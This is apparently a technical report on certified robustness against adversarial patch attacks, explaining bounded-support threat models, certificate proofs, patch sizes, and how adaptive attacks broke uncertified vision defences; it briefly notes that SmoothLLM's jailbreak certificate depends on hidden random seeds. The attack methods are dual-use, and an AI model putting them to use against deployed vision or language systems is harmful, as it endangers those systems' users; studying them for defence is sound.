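# Bounded-support threat models in certified robustness proofs: patches, textures and adaptive attackers

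## What does a certified robustness proof promise?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning security that uses proofs, whereas most of the field relies on tests. A researcher defines a class of attacks and then proves, one input at a time, that no attack in the class can make a model give a wrong output. Most of this work concerns models that take images as input. One much-studied class contains every change confined to a small region of the image, whatever the new pixels look like. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a defence for camera-guided robots, calls this assumption the bounded-support threat model. Researchers have used the same assumption since 2020 in defences against printed stickers.

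### Stickers that change the label

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 labels, such as "volcano" and "tiger cat". Current classifiers are neural networks, which get their weights from training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the network returns a wrong label, although a person would still recognise the content. In the best-known early cases, the attacker changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice.

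Those attacks require access to the image file. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed the change to be visible but confined it to one spot. They optimised the pixels of a single patch over many random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. Then they printed it on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. The network VGG16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted into test images in the same way, was much less effective, so the effect does not come merely from adding a second object. This is called a patch attack, and newer systems are still vulnerable to it. In a trial by Lu and colleagues, a printed patch cut a robot arm's success at a pick-and-place task from 90% to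 40%, though over only ten attempts.

An adversarial patch can be small. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used a 42 by 42 pixel square on 299 by 299 pixel images, about 2% of the area, and put it in a corner where it did not cover the main object. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, summarise the result as a fall in ImageNet accuracy to 0%.

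That 0% accuracy applies to an attacker who can feed the network values that no camera produces. Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 target labels and tried each on 100 unseen images, and the network never returned the original label. But they had let the patches take values outside the range that an image file can store. With valid pixel values, the patches caused an error in 78.9% of attempts. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, later ran the attack on the ImageNet validation set with valid values and a fresh patch for each image, and accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00%. For an attacker who has to print the patch, 11% is the better guide, although it also comes from digital patches.

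### The attacker as a set

The two LaVAN figures differ because the attackers differ, and a proof has to specify which attacker it covers. It does this with a threat model, which in its most precise form is a set, A(x), of every image the attacker could substitute for x. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), for example, defines A(x) as the set of images that match x outside one square of limited size and take any values between 0 and 1 inside it. This set excludes LaVAN's out-of-range patches but includes x itself, since an attacker may choose to change nothing.

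Such a set is enormous. A 42 × 42 pixel patch fits on a 299 × 299 pixel image in 258 × 258 = 66,564 positions. At each position, the patch has 42 × 42 × 3 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has more than 12,000 digits.

A certificate for a defended model D, on an image x with true label y, is a proof that

D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

A certified robustness proof covers every attack in a defined set. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 such defences by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, identifies the word "every" as the biggest difficulty and as what separates certified defences from heuristic ones. Each proof concerns only one image, one model and one set. If the attacker uses a patch larger than the set allows, the proof no longer applies, and the model may or may not resist the attack.

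An attacker can produce too many images to run the network on each one, so a proof must cover many of them with one calculation. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), the first work to certify robustness against patches, does this with interval arithmetic. For a given patch position, the method keeps the value of each pixel outside the patch and replaces each pixel inside it with the interval from 0 to 1, which covers all possible contents. It then computes the resulting intervals layer by layer, ending with a lower and an upper bound on each label's score. If the lower bound for the true label is above the upper bound for every other label, no patch at that position can change the network's answer. The image is certified if this holds for every position.

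If an image passes the check, no patch can break it. The check may also fail on an image that is robust to every patch, because the computed intervals are usually wider than the range of scores that actual patches can produce. Failure to certify is therefore not evidence of an attack.

A certificate also holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because A(x) lists the images an attacker can produce and places no condition on how they found them. It therefore covers white-box attacks, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture.

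### What a test leaves open

An empirical test runs one attack algorithm on each test image and counts how many labels stay the same. For each image, it checks only a few of the members of A(x) counted above. Whether these include any that change the label depends on how good the algorithm is.

The defence that Naseer and colleagues proposed shows how a defence can fail even after fairly careful testing. Adversarial patches contain abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so they smoothed the image wherever such changes were dense. Under the 42-pixel attack, accuracy with the defence was 70.90%, almost the same as the 71.05% it had on clean images. They also tried an attack built to get past this kind of preprocessing, and found their method more resistant to it than the other defences they compared. But when Chiang and colleagues attacked the same defence, the result depended almost wholly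 on whether the attack took the smoothing into account when it computed its gradients. Accuracy on their test images was 78% when the attack ignored the smoothing and 14% when it didn't. Accuracy with a second defence, which searched for the patch and masked it, fell from 56% to 13% when the attack took that defence into account.

According to NIST, researchers in the field tend to publish defences after testing them against relatively weak attackers, and stronger attacks then break them.

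### A hundred test images

Suppose a defended classifier gets 90 of 100 labelled test images right when nobody interferes. A tester then runs one attack algorithm on every image, and the classifier still gets 80 right. Separately, a certification procedure finds robustness proofs for 60.

| Number of images | Clean image | Under the tested patch | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | yes |
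| 20 | right | right | no |
| 10 | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under the tested attack is 80%, and certified accuracy is 60%. *MRCert*, a recent paper on patch defences, gives the standard formulas. As *MRCert* (2026) has it, with N test images,

clean accuracy = (number of images with D(x) = y) / N,

certified accuracy = (number of images with D(x) = y and a certificate) / N.

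The second formula includes the condition D(x) = y because some procedures, including Levine and Feizi's, prove only that the label cannot change. That label can still be wrong, and the condition excludes images for which it is.

The 20 images in the second row are uncertain. The tested patch did not break them, but the procedure could not prove them safe. A stronger patch might break them, or the proof method might be too coarse to certify them. Robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every allowed attack, therefore lies between 60% and 80% in this example. Chiang and colleagues make the general point that testing gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and certification gives a lower one.

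Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under an attack that stays within the threat model. Such an attack turns an image x into some x′ in A(x), the set of images the threat model allows. If x is certified, the classifier D gives the correct label y for every image in A(x), so D(x′) = y. Suppose that 60 of 100 test images are certified and that D classifies 80 correctly under existing attacks. If a new attack within the threat model breaks 12 more images, the tested accuracy drops from 80% to 68%, but the certified accuracy stays at 60%. A measured accuracy of 55% would mean that the attack had left A(x), or that the proof or the code contained a mistake.

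By the same argument, certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because A(x) includes x itself. A defence that reduces clean accuracy therefore also lowers the maximum certified accuracy it can reach.

On real data, the gap between tested and certified accuracy can be far wider than in the toy case. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image and compares the resulting predictions, to two networks that classify traffic signs. With ordinary training, the defended networks kept 72.8% and 74.6% accuracy under a patch covering 2.4% of the image, but their certified accuracy was only 1.7% and 4.8%. After training that prepared the networks for masked images, accuracy under the patch rose to 80.9% and 85.7%, and certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Testing alone would have shown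 only a modest improvement. The tested figures also probably overstate robustness, because the patch targeted the undefended network, and one designed against the defence might well do more damage. The experiment used 2,000 test images, one training run per setting and only digital patches.

In 2021, Xiang and colleagues reported that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere on the image. The 62.1% is the share of labelled test images for which their procedure proved the prediction correct under any such patch. The procedure checks predictions against the true label, which is unknown for new images, and they state that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images in use. The figure estimates how often the guarantee would hold on images similar to the test set, and the images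 in use may not be similar.

### Recovery and detection

The certificate defined above demands the right label even under attack. Researchers call this certified recovery. Certified detection asks for less:

D(x′) is either y or an alarm, for every x′ in A(x),

together with D(x) = y, and no alarm, on the clean image. Without that extra clause, a system that always raised the alarm would qualify.

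Minority Reports, a detection defence from 2020, slides a mask large enough to cover the whole patch across every position in the image and records the classifier's prediction each time. At least one mask must hide the patch completely, and the prediction made with that mask is likely to be correct. If the predictions disagree, the system raises an alarm. To get a wrong label through, an attacker would have to make all the predictions agree on it, including the one made with the patch hidden. The certificate rules this out for images whose masked predictions were all correct before the patch was added.

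The weakness of detection is that an attacker may only want to trigger the alarm. Any patch that makes the predictions disagree will do this, and a sticker left on a road sign can do it for every passing car. Xiang and colleagues raise this objection in *PatchCleanser*: the attacker can force the model to abstain every time, which is serious for a driverless car with no human to take over. In NIST's vocabulary, the defence blocks an integrity violation (a wrong output) but still allows an availability breakdown (no usable output). *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise identifies frequent use of a fall-back as the drawback of detection. How serious this is depends on the fall-back, since a photo service can send doubtful images to a person but a car at speed has fewer options.

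Detection defences can also raise false alarms on clean images. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues found that three detection papers, as of December 2022, had not counted these alarms as errors when reporting clean performance. Even when they are counted, a detection percentage should not be ranked against a recovery percentage. If a detection defence certified 75 of the 100 toy images and a recovery defence certified 60, an attacker could not obtain a wrong label on any of the 75 but might still turn all of them into alarms.

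## What does it mean that an attack has bounded support?

A certificate covers exactly the attacks in the set A(x), so the definition of that set decides how much the proof is worth. The support of an attack is the set of pixels that the attack changes. In the bounded-support threat model, the support has to fit inside one region R from a known family, and inside R the attacker can do anything. An attacked image therefore has the form

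x′ = (1 − 1_R) ⊙ x + 1_R ⊙ d.

Here 1_R is a grid with the value 1 at every pixel in R and 0 everywhere else, d is an image the attacker chooses, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps x outside R, and the second puts d inside R. A(x) contains every x′ that some allowed region R and some valid image d can produce.

Lu and colleagues apply this formula to each camera image their robot receives. *CertMask* (2025), a defence for image classifiers, uses it with a rectangle of known width and height. The notation varies, and some papers put 0 inside the region and 1 outside, but the set is the same.

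### What is limited and what is free

The family of regions sets all the limits. In the usual family, R is a single square of P × P pixels, aligned with the edges of the image, and it can be anywhere. This fixes the size, shape and number of regions. A family can also restrict their location. When Chiang and colleagues broke two earlier defences, they used patches only in the corners of the image. This made their result stronger, because a defence that fails against patches in the corners also fails when patches can be anywhere. For their own certificates, they allowed every position.

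The attacker can choose any content d and produce it by any method. *CertMask* therefore claims to handle "unrestricted patch attacks", but "unrestricted" does not apply to size, since the paper's threat model assumes that the defender knows the patch size.

If even one pixel outside R changes by a single brightness level, the image is no longer in A(x), unless another allowed region contains all the changes.

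### A square of 38 pixels

Lu and colleagues fix P at 38 in one series of experiments. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, a 38 × 38 square contains 38² = 1,444 of the 50,176 pixels, or 2.9%. Its left edge can be in any of 224 − 38 + 1 = 187 columns and its top edge in any of 187 rows, which gives 187² = 34,969 positions. With three colour channels, the attacker sets 1,444 × 3 = 4,332 values.

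The proof has to hold for all 34,969 allowed squares. Some defences avoid checking each square separately by using covering masks, a small fixed set of masks. For each allowed square, at least one mask in the set hides it completely.

### Patches that are not square

A certificate for squares also covers a patch of any other shape that fits inside an allowed square. Suppose all the changed pixels lie inside an allowed square R, and let d be the attacked image x′. The formula then returns x outside R, where nothing changed, and x′ inside R. The result is x′ itself, so x′ belongs to A(x) whatever shape the changed pixels form. As Chiang and colleagues explain, an attacker who may alter a whole square may also alter only some of its pixels.

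For P = 38, this covers a round sticker 38 pixels across, a letter of that height and width, or a few separate dots. Lu and colleagues describe the attacked region as connected, but the argument above doesn't rely on this. The set includes two small stickers inside the same 38-pixel square, but not two at opposite ends of the image.

Whether the certificate covers a patch depends on the patch's width and height. A 60 × 4 pixel strip has only 240 pixels, a sixth of the certified square's area, but no 38-pixel square can enclose it. Rotation also matters, because a square sticker that is 38 pixels wide when upright spans about 54 pixels when turned 45 degrees. To fit at every angle, the sticker's sides can be at most 38/√2, or just under 27 pixels, which limits it to half the certified area.

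Real patches do not have to be square, so Chiang and colleagues trained networks to be certifiable against squares and then ran the certification with other shapes of the same pixel count. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For rectangles, they tried several proportions, some with slightly more pixels than the square, and reported the worst result.

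| Shape (about 25 pixels) | Certified accuracy, MNIST | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| Parallelogram | 55.2% | 30.7% |
| Diamond | 53.6% | 30.1% |
| Rectangle | 50.9% | 25.1% |
| Line | 32.4% | 29.0% |

They call the transfer surprisingly good, and it is for most shapes. The exception is the line on MNIST, where certified accuracy falls by 27 points. With only four pixels, though, the line did slightly better than the square, at 92.5% against 91.6%.

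Each percentage in the table comes from a separate proof, in which the interval calculation ran over all positions of that particular shape, so the result does not extend the square certificate to other shapes. The empirical finding is that a network trained for squares often passes the check for other shapes too, which may not hold for other networks or datasets. A defender who has run only the check for 5 × 5 squares has proved nothing about a 25-pixel line, which would need a 25 × 25 square to enclose it.

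The defender has to enlarge the family to get a proof for more shapes. Xiang and colleagues did this for every rectangle of up to 1% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 502 pixels. They showed that six rectangles (height × width) are enough to enclose them all: 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. If the attacker's rectangle is at most 5 pixels high, it fits inside the first. If it is between 6 and 12 pixels high, its width is at most 502/6, so it fits inside the second. The remaining cases work the same way. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% for this family, about 18 points lower than the 68.2% for a single 1% square.

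### Comparison with limits on the amount of change

Much of the work on adversarial examples limits how much the attacker can change an image but not where. Two common measures of the change are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical L∞ limit is 4/255, or four brightness levels.

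A 38-pixel patch can change 4,332 values by as much as 1 each, so its L2 distance can reach √4,332 ≈ 65.8. It reaches that maximum only if every original value is 0 or 1 and the attacker flips each to the other extreme. On a mid-grey background, the maximum is half that. Changing all 150,528 values of the image by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1. The patch can therefore move the image more than ten times as far while leaving 97% of its values unchanged.

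| Attack on a 224 × 224 colour image | Pixels it may change | Largest change per value | Largest L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, P = 38 | 1,444, all in one square | 1 | 65.8 |
| L∞ limit of 4/255 | all 50,176 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| Sparse, k = 1,444 | any 1,444 | 1 | 65.8 |

Neither of the first two sets contains the other. Turning one black pixel white is an allowed patch, but it changes the pixel's values by about 64 times the L∞ limit. Brightening the whole image by one level is within the L∞ limit, but the change does not fit inside a 38-pixel square. The L∞ set also contains far more images. If each value can move up or down by at most four levels, it has nine options, and the number of possible images has more than 140,000 digits, compared with about 10,400 digits for the patch set.

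Patch certificates are possible because the attack leaves most of the image unchanged. An L2 certificate with a radius of 65.8 would cover every 38-pixel patch, but it would also have to cover a change of 43 brightness levels to every value in the image. If a photograph's values have a standard deviation below 0.17, an attacker could stay within that radius and replace the whole photograph with uniform grey, and no classifier can identify the content of a blank image.

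Protection against patches does not carry over to L∞ attacks either. Levine and Feizi tested their certified patch defence with an L∞ attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The defence was somewhat less accurate under that attack than an undefended network, although they describe the difference as not dramatic.

The case for bounded support is that it resembles what someone can do to a physical scene. Chiang and colleagues argue that an attacker who uses stickers or paint cannot realistically change the whole image, because the altered object may fill only a small part of it.

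### Scattered pixels and randomized ablation

Sparse attacks are more similar to patches. In a sparse attack, also known as an L0 attack, the attacker may change any k pixels to any values. The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ. Every square patch of side P is a sparse attack with k = P², as *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for classifiers that return several labels per image, also notes. But most sparse attacks are not patches. With k = 1,444 on a 224 × 224 image, the number of ways to choose the pixels has more than 2,800 digits, while a 38 × 38 patch, which covers the same number of pixels, has only 34,969 possible positions.

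A certificate against sparse attacks with k = P² would therefore cover every patch of side P, along with strips and scattered dots of the same pixel count, but such a certificate is hard to obtain. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed hiding most of the image. They train a network to classify images from m randomly chosen pixels, replacing the others with a special "no information" value. To classify a new image, they draw many random selections of m pixels, run the network on each and return the most frequent label.

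The proof rests on the selections that miss the attacker's pixels. For these, the clean and the attacked image look identical to the network, so its answer is the same. If the image has n pixels, the probability that a random selection includes at least one of the k attacked pixels is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attack can change the share of selections that vote for any label by at most Δ. If the true label gets more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes on the clean image, it keeps a majority on every attacked one. Levine and Feizi cannot run all the selections, so they estimate the vote share from 10,000 random ones, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

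On MNIST, where n = 784, the method worked best with m = 45. If the attacker can change 8 pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the network has to be right on more than 88% of the selections, which it was for over half of the test images. On ImageNet, the median number of pixels the attacker could change without breaking the guarantee was 16, or 0.03% of the image, across 400 test images. A concurrent method replaced the hidden pixels with random colours, which the network could not distinguish from genuine pixels, and its median was less than one pixel.

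These numbers are far too small for patches. A 5 × 5 patch has 25 pixels, and with m = 45 on MNIST, Δ rises to about 0.78. Certification is then impossible, because the network would have to be right on 128% of the selections. A smaller m lowers Δ but leaves the network too few pixels to classify most digits correctly. With five pixels, it classified only 32% of the digits correctly, and certified accuracy against 25 changed pixels was 7.6%.

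Knowing that the attacked pixels are adjacent helps the defender a great deal, because the defender can then keep adjacent pixels too. Levine and Feizi's later work on patches illustrates this with a 3 × 3 patch on an 8 × 8 image. Four pixels picked at random include at least one from the patch with probability 0.463, while a 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch with probability 0.25.

The difference grows with the size of the image. For the 38-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, Δ stays below one half only if the defender keeps at most 23 scattered pixels, which are too few to tell which of a thousand kinds of object the image shows. If the defender keeps a square block instead, the same condition allows a block of 121 × 121 pixels, more than a quarter of the image.

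On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, Levine and Feizi certified 13.3% of images using scattered pixels and 57.6% using a vertical band. Some of that gain comes from removing sampling error, since there are few enough possible bands to run the network on every one. Most of it comes from the shape of the attack, because they still certified 50.4% on a validation set when they sampled the bands at random. That part of the gain is lost if the attacker can scatter the 25 pixels.

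Contiguity may matter little for very small attacks. Chiang and colleagues adapted their interval method to sparse attacks and certified 90.8% of MNIST images against any 4 changed pixels, compared with 91.5% against a 2 × 2 patch. Certificates against sparse attacks have improved since 2019. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports higher certified accuracy than any single setting of randomized ablation over a large range of attack sizes, on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. Both results are for attacks much smaller than 1,444 pixels.

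### Who chooses P

The defender chooses P, but the attacker can exceed it. Xiang and colleagues describe P as a conservative estimate of the patch size and list the dependence on it as a limitation, since an underestimate undermines the robustness. They add that defences against L∞ and L2 attacks have the same problem, because they also require an estimate of how large a change to expect.

An estimate that is too large costs certified accuracy. The following figures are for PatchCleanser on 224 × 224 ImageNet images.

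| Side of the square | Share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| about 22 pixels | 1% | 66.4% |
| about 32 pixels | 2% | 62.1% |
| about 39 pixels | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% |

Going from a 1% patch to a 3% patch triples the area and lowers certified accuracy by about 7 points, while accuracy on clean images hardly changes. A defender who is unsure which size to assume therefore has good reason to choose the larger one. At 25% the drop is severe, and some of it is unavoidable because a patch that large can hide the whole object, leaving no correct answer to recover. Lu and colleagues found a similar drop for robots. With the mask size fixed, the rates of successful tasks and certified tasks both fell as P grew.

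Convention has strongly influenced the patch sizes used in published experiments. Xiang and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers to keep results comparable, using 1%, 2% and 3% of the image area for ImageNet and 0.4% and 2.4% for CIFAR-10. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* also uses 2.4%, which is a square of 20 × 20 pixels on its 128 × 128 images. If a road sign 60 cm wide fills such an image, that square corresponds to a sticker about 9 cm wide, and anyone can print a larger one. For a deployed system, the estimate of patch size should start from the stickers an attacker could plausibly attach and the closest distance at which the camera will see them.

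One way to avoid relying on a single guess is to report results for a range of sizes, as *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* does for patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide. A proof cannot leave the size open. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), another patch defence, assumes only that the region is of unknown size and much smaller than the image. This realistically describes what a defender knows, but it does not define which images belong to A(x), the set a certificate has to cover.

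## Why does a proof over bounded support hold against adaptive attackers?

The set A(x) limits what an attacker can change in an image, but not what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Researchers turned to proofs because defences without them kept failing against such attackers.

### How defences without proofs fail

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues broke two defences with attacks designed specifically for them. One was Naseer and colleagues' smoothing. The other was Hayes's 2018 digital watermarking, which masks areas where the network's error is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Larger patches did more damage. The table gives the accuracy that remained on ImageNet photographs.

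| Side of the patch | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack uses it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

These attacks follow gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. To defeat the smoothing, Chiang and colleagues included it in the gradient calculation, so that the optimisation favoured patches that still worked after smoothing. The masking step in digital watermarking has no usable gradient, so they applied it normally when running the network but calculated the gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Naseer and colleagues had found the smoothing resistant to an attack using this same approximation, so a defence can withstand one adaptive attack and fail against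 another that is no more complicated.

Newer defences have the same weakness. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed optimised patterns on shirts and trousers and tested them against nine defences for a person detector, a network that draws boxes around people. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no confident, well-placed box around the wearer.

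One of the nine was adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Clothes designed against the undefended detector hid the wearer from the adversarially trained one in only 5.47% of frames, but clothes designed against that detector itself hid the wearer in 76.56%. Both attacks used shirts and trousers, so the difference comes from the pattern rather than the size of the attack.

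Zhang and colleagues then optimised a single pattern against three detectors at once: the undefended one, the adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually large values inside the network. This pattern hid the wearer in at least 64.84% of frames under each of the nine defences, and in 96.09% with no defence. Seven of the nine were not used to optimise the pattern, so the attacker did not need to know about them. For two of those seven, the attack success rates were the same as for the undefended detector with every set of clothes.

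The experiment is evidence against these nine defences, but it does not show that a certified defence would have protected the detector, because the clothes cover far more of the image than the squares in most patch certificates.

### Where empirical defences do better

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine empirical and two certified defences. Their benchmark has 94,000 images with 94 different patches, which they made with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They also designed adaptive attacks against the empirical defences. These attacks easily bypassed SAC, which trains a network to find patches and then removes them, but had little effect on PAD, which uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to locate the patch.

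They attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of that model, which makes its gradients hard to optimise. Another defence, DIFFender, held up fairly well because its generative model's output is partly random. Both explanations suggest that a harmful patch is hard to find, but neither implies that none exists. A better search might still find one, as it did against the smoothing.

Against a fixed attack, the certified defences scored lower than two empirical defences, PAD and NutNet. Zheng and colleagues measured average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more people and draws fewer false boxes. With one patch from an existing attack method, the undefended YOLOv3 detector scored 32.20%. The better of the two certified defences raised this to 69.16%, while PAD reached 86.57% and NutNet 87.42%. These are all measured scores, so 69.16% is not the certified defence's proven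 minimum.

A defender who expects only existing patches would do better with NutNet. (PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most live uses.) The case for a certified defence depends on attackers adapting, which they can do by studying how published defences work.

### The attacker moves second

The argument that a certificate survives adaptation is short:

1. The defender fixes the defended model D, including its weights and every other setting.
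2. The attacker studies D and the image x, and then chooses any method of attack.
3. The method produces some image x′ in A(x), because the threat model allows no others.
4. The certificate establishes D(x′) = y for every image in A(x), and so for this one.

Knowledge of the defence affects only the choice in step 2. The attacker may choose a different member of A(x), but the set stays the same, and the proof already covers all of it.

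Suppose A(x) contains six images and D misclassifies one of them. An attacker who picks at random succeeds one time in six, while an attacker who knows D picks the misclassified image and succeeds every time. But if D classifies all six correctly, both attackers always fail.

An attack strategy is a function s that takes the image x and the defence D and returns an attacked image s(x, D) in A(x). A test establishes D(s(x, D)) = y for the one strategy the tester ran, while a certificate establishes it for every s, including strategies nobody has invented yet. *PatchDEMUX* likewise concludes that future adaptive attacks cannot undo such a guarantee.

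Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) present *PATCHCURE*, a family of defences that trade robustness against computing time. They give the example of a certified accuracy of 61.6% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. No attacker limited to one such patch can push accuracy on that test set below 61.6%, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, puts the patch anywhere and designs a new one for each image. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so 61.6% of it would be 30,800 images, each with its own proof. Because of this guarantee, Xiang, Wu and colleagues concentrate on certified accuracy rather than on tests with particular adaptive attacks.

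Knowing the defence still helps an attacker who can choose the target. The 61.6% is an average over a test set, and an attacker with the defence and the correct labels can run the certification procedure to find the images that have no certificate. Someone who wants to deface any one of a city's road signs needs only one on which the defence fails. Uncertified images are often easy to attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier certified detection defences fail to certify about a quarter of ImageNet images. In its experiments, the vast majority of attacks on uncertified images succeeded without raising an alarm.

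### What the argument requires

Step 4 fails if the proof leaves out any allowed region, because an attacker who knows the procedure can put the patch there. A 5 × 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image. To save time in training, Chiang and colleagues used only a few randomly chosen positions for each image. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which comes from certification, where they checked all 784 positions.

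The deployed system also has to be the one in the proof. Xiang and colleagues' main theorem in *PATCHCURE* explicitly assumes that its procedures are implemented correctly. One procedure calculates how many of the network's internal features a patch can reach and rounds the result up. A program that rounded down would miss a feature and could issue false certificates, and an attacker who read the code might notice the error. Retraining the network changes D, so the old certificates no longer apply.

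A(x) contains only altered images, so the proof covers an attacker who can read the network's weights but not one who can change them.

### Certificates that hold with high probability

A defence that makes random choices needs a further condition, because D may then give different answers to the same image. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, for instance, has too many possible pixel selections to count every vote. With 45 of 784 pixels visible, the number of selections has 74 digits. The certificates are therefore based on a random sample, and each holds with 95% confidence.

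Testing 1,000 images at that level could wrongly certify up to 50 of them on average. The real number is probably much smaller, since sampling error matters only when the vote is close to the threshold. A larger sample reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Levine and Feizi removed the randomness from their later defence against patches. Its vertical bands have at most 32 positions on a 32-pixel-wide image, so it can count every vote. This makes the certificate deterministic, meaning that it has no chance of being wrong if the code is correct. Most of the certified patch defences in this report are deterministic, but Zhou and colleagues note that ScaleCert, a detection defence from 2021, lacks a deterministic guarantee.

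Certificates for randomized defences also assume that the attacker does not know the random draws, though the attacker may know the method. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, which protects language models by randomly changing characters in several copies of a prompt. The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot see the random seeds, the numbers that determine which characters change. An attacker who knew the seeds could predict the changes and search for a prompt that still works after them. Similarly, an attacker who knew in advance which pixels randomized ablation would select could alter the pixels it selects most often. A deterministic defence makes no random draws, so its certificate does not need this assumption.

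A defence can combine deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. In *CertVLA*, Lu and colleagues prove deterministically that at least one of the predictions they compare is free of the attacker's pixels. They use unattacked runs of the robot to calibrate how far the predictions may differ, so that a new unattacked run passes the check with probability at least 1 − α. Their main experiments set α to 0.5, which makes the guaranteed minimum only one half. This probability concerns how often the system issues a certificate when nobody attacks, and any certificate it issues is still deterministic.

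### Why unlimited pixel values help the proof

Letting the attacker use any pixel values makes the proof simpler, because it doesn't have to model how a physical attack looks on camera, as a simulation must. Zhang and colleagues simulated viewpoints and shifts of the pattern on the body, among other things, but the simulation still gave a misleading result for Jedi, a defence that removes unusually irregular areas. Jedi did best of the nine defences against the combined pattern in the rendered images. With the real clothes it came fifth, and the detector missed the wearer in 87.50% of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good digital result to unrealistic rendering.

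A proof over arbitrary content needs no such model. Ink, creases in the paper, glare on the patch and camera noise within it together produce some combination of pixel values, and A(x) already includes every combination. Lu and colleagues therefore assume nothing about how the attacker designs or prints the patch. They require only that its footprint, the region where it appears in the camera image, fits inside an allowed square.

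A(x) also includes patches that no printer could produce. The proof still holds, because a proof for a set covers all of its subsets. Including these patches may lower certified accuracy, since an image can lose its certificate because of a patch that nobody could make. In defences that use masks, though, the patch's content does not affect the calculation, because a mask that hides the whole patch leaves the same image whatever was underneath.

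### Why the region needs a limit

The region cannot also be unlimited. If the attacker may replace the whole image, they can turn a photograph of a volcano into one of a tiger cat, and "tiger cat" is then the sensible answer. A(x) would contain every possible image for every x, so certifying both photographs would require D to return both "volcano" and "tiger cat" for the same input. A classifier that always answers "volcano" could still be certified on that class, but it would be right on only one ImageNet photograph in a thousand if all classes are equally common.

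A similar conflict can arise with smaller regions. Let x₁ and x₂ be images with different labels. If some image belongs to both A(x₁) and A(x₂), no defence can guarantee the correct label for both. Such an image exists whenever x₁ and x₂ differ only inside two allowed squares, because the attacker can start with x₁ and copy in one square from x₂. The result differs from x₁ only in that square and from x₂ only in the other.

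A patch that covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign can turn a 30 into an 80, or an 80 into a 30. Certificates against small patches are still possible because photographs of different kinds of object usually differ over most of the frame.

The attacker's knowledge becomes useful again at this limit, because the attacker knows the size P that a printed patch has to exceed. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls the guarantees of PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, brittle because they disappear if the patch is even slightly larger than the assumed size.

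### Attackers who react during a task

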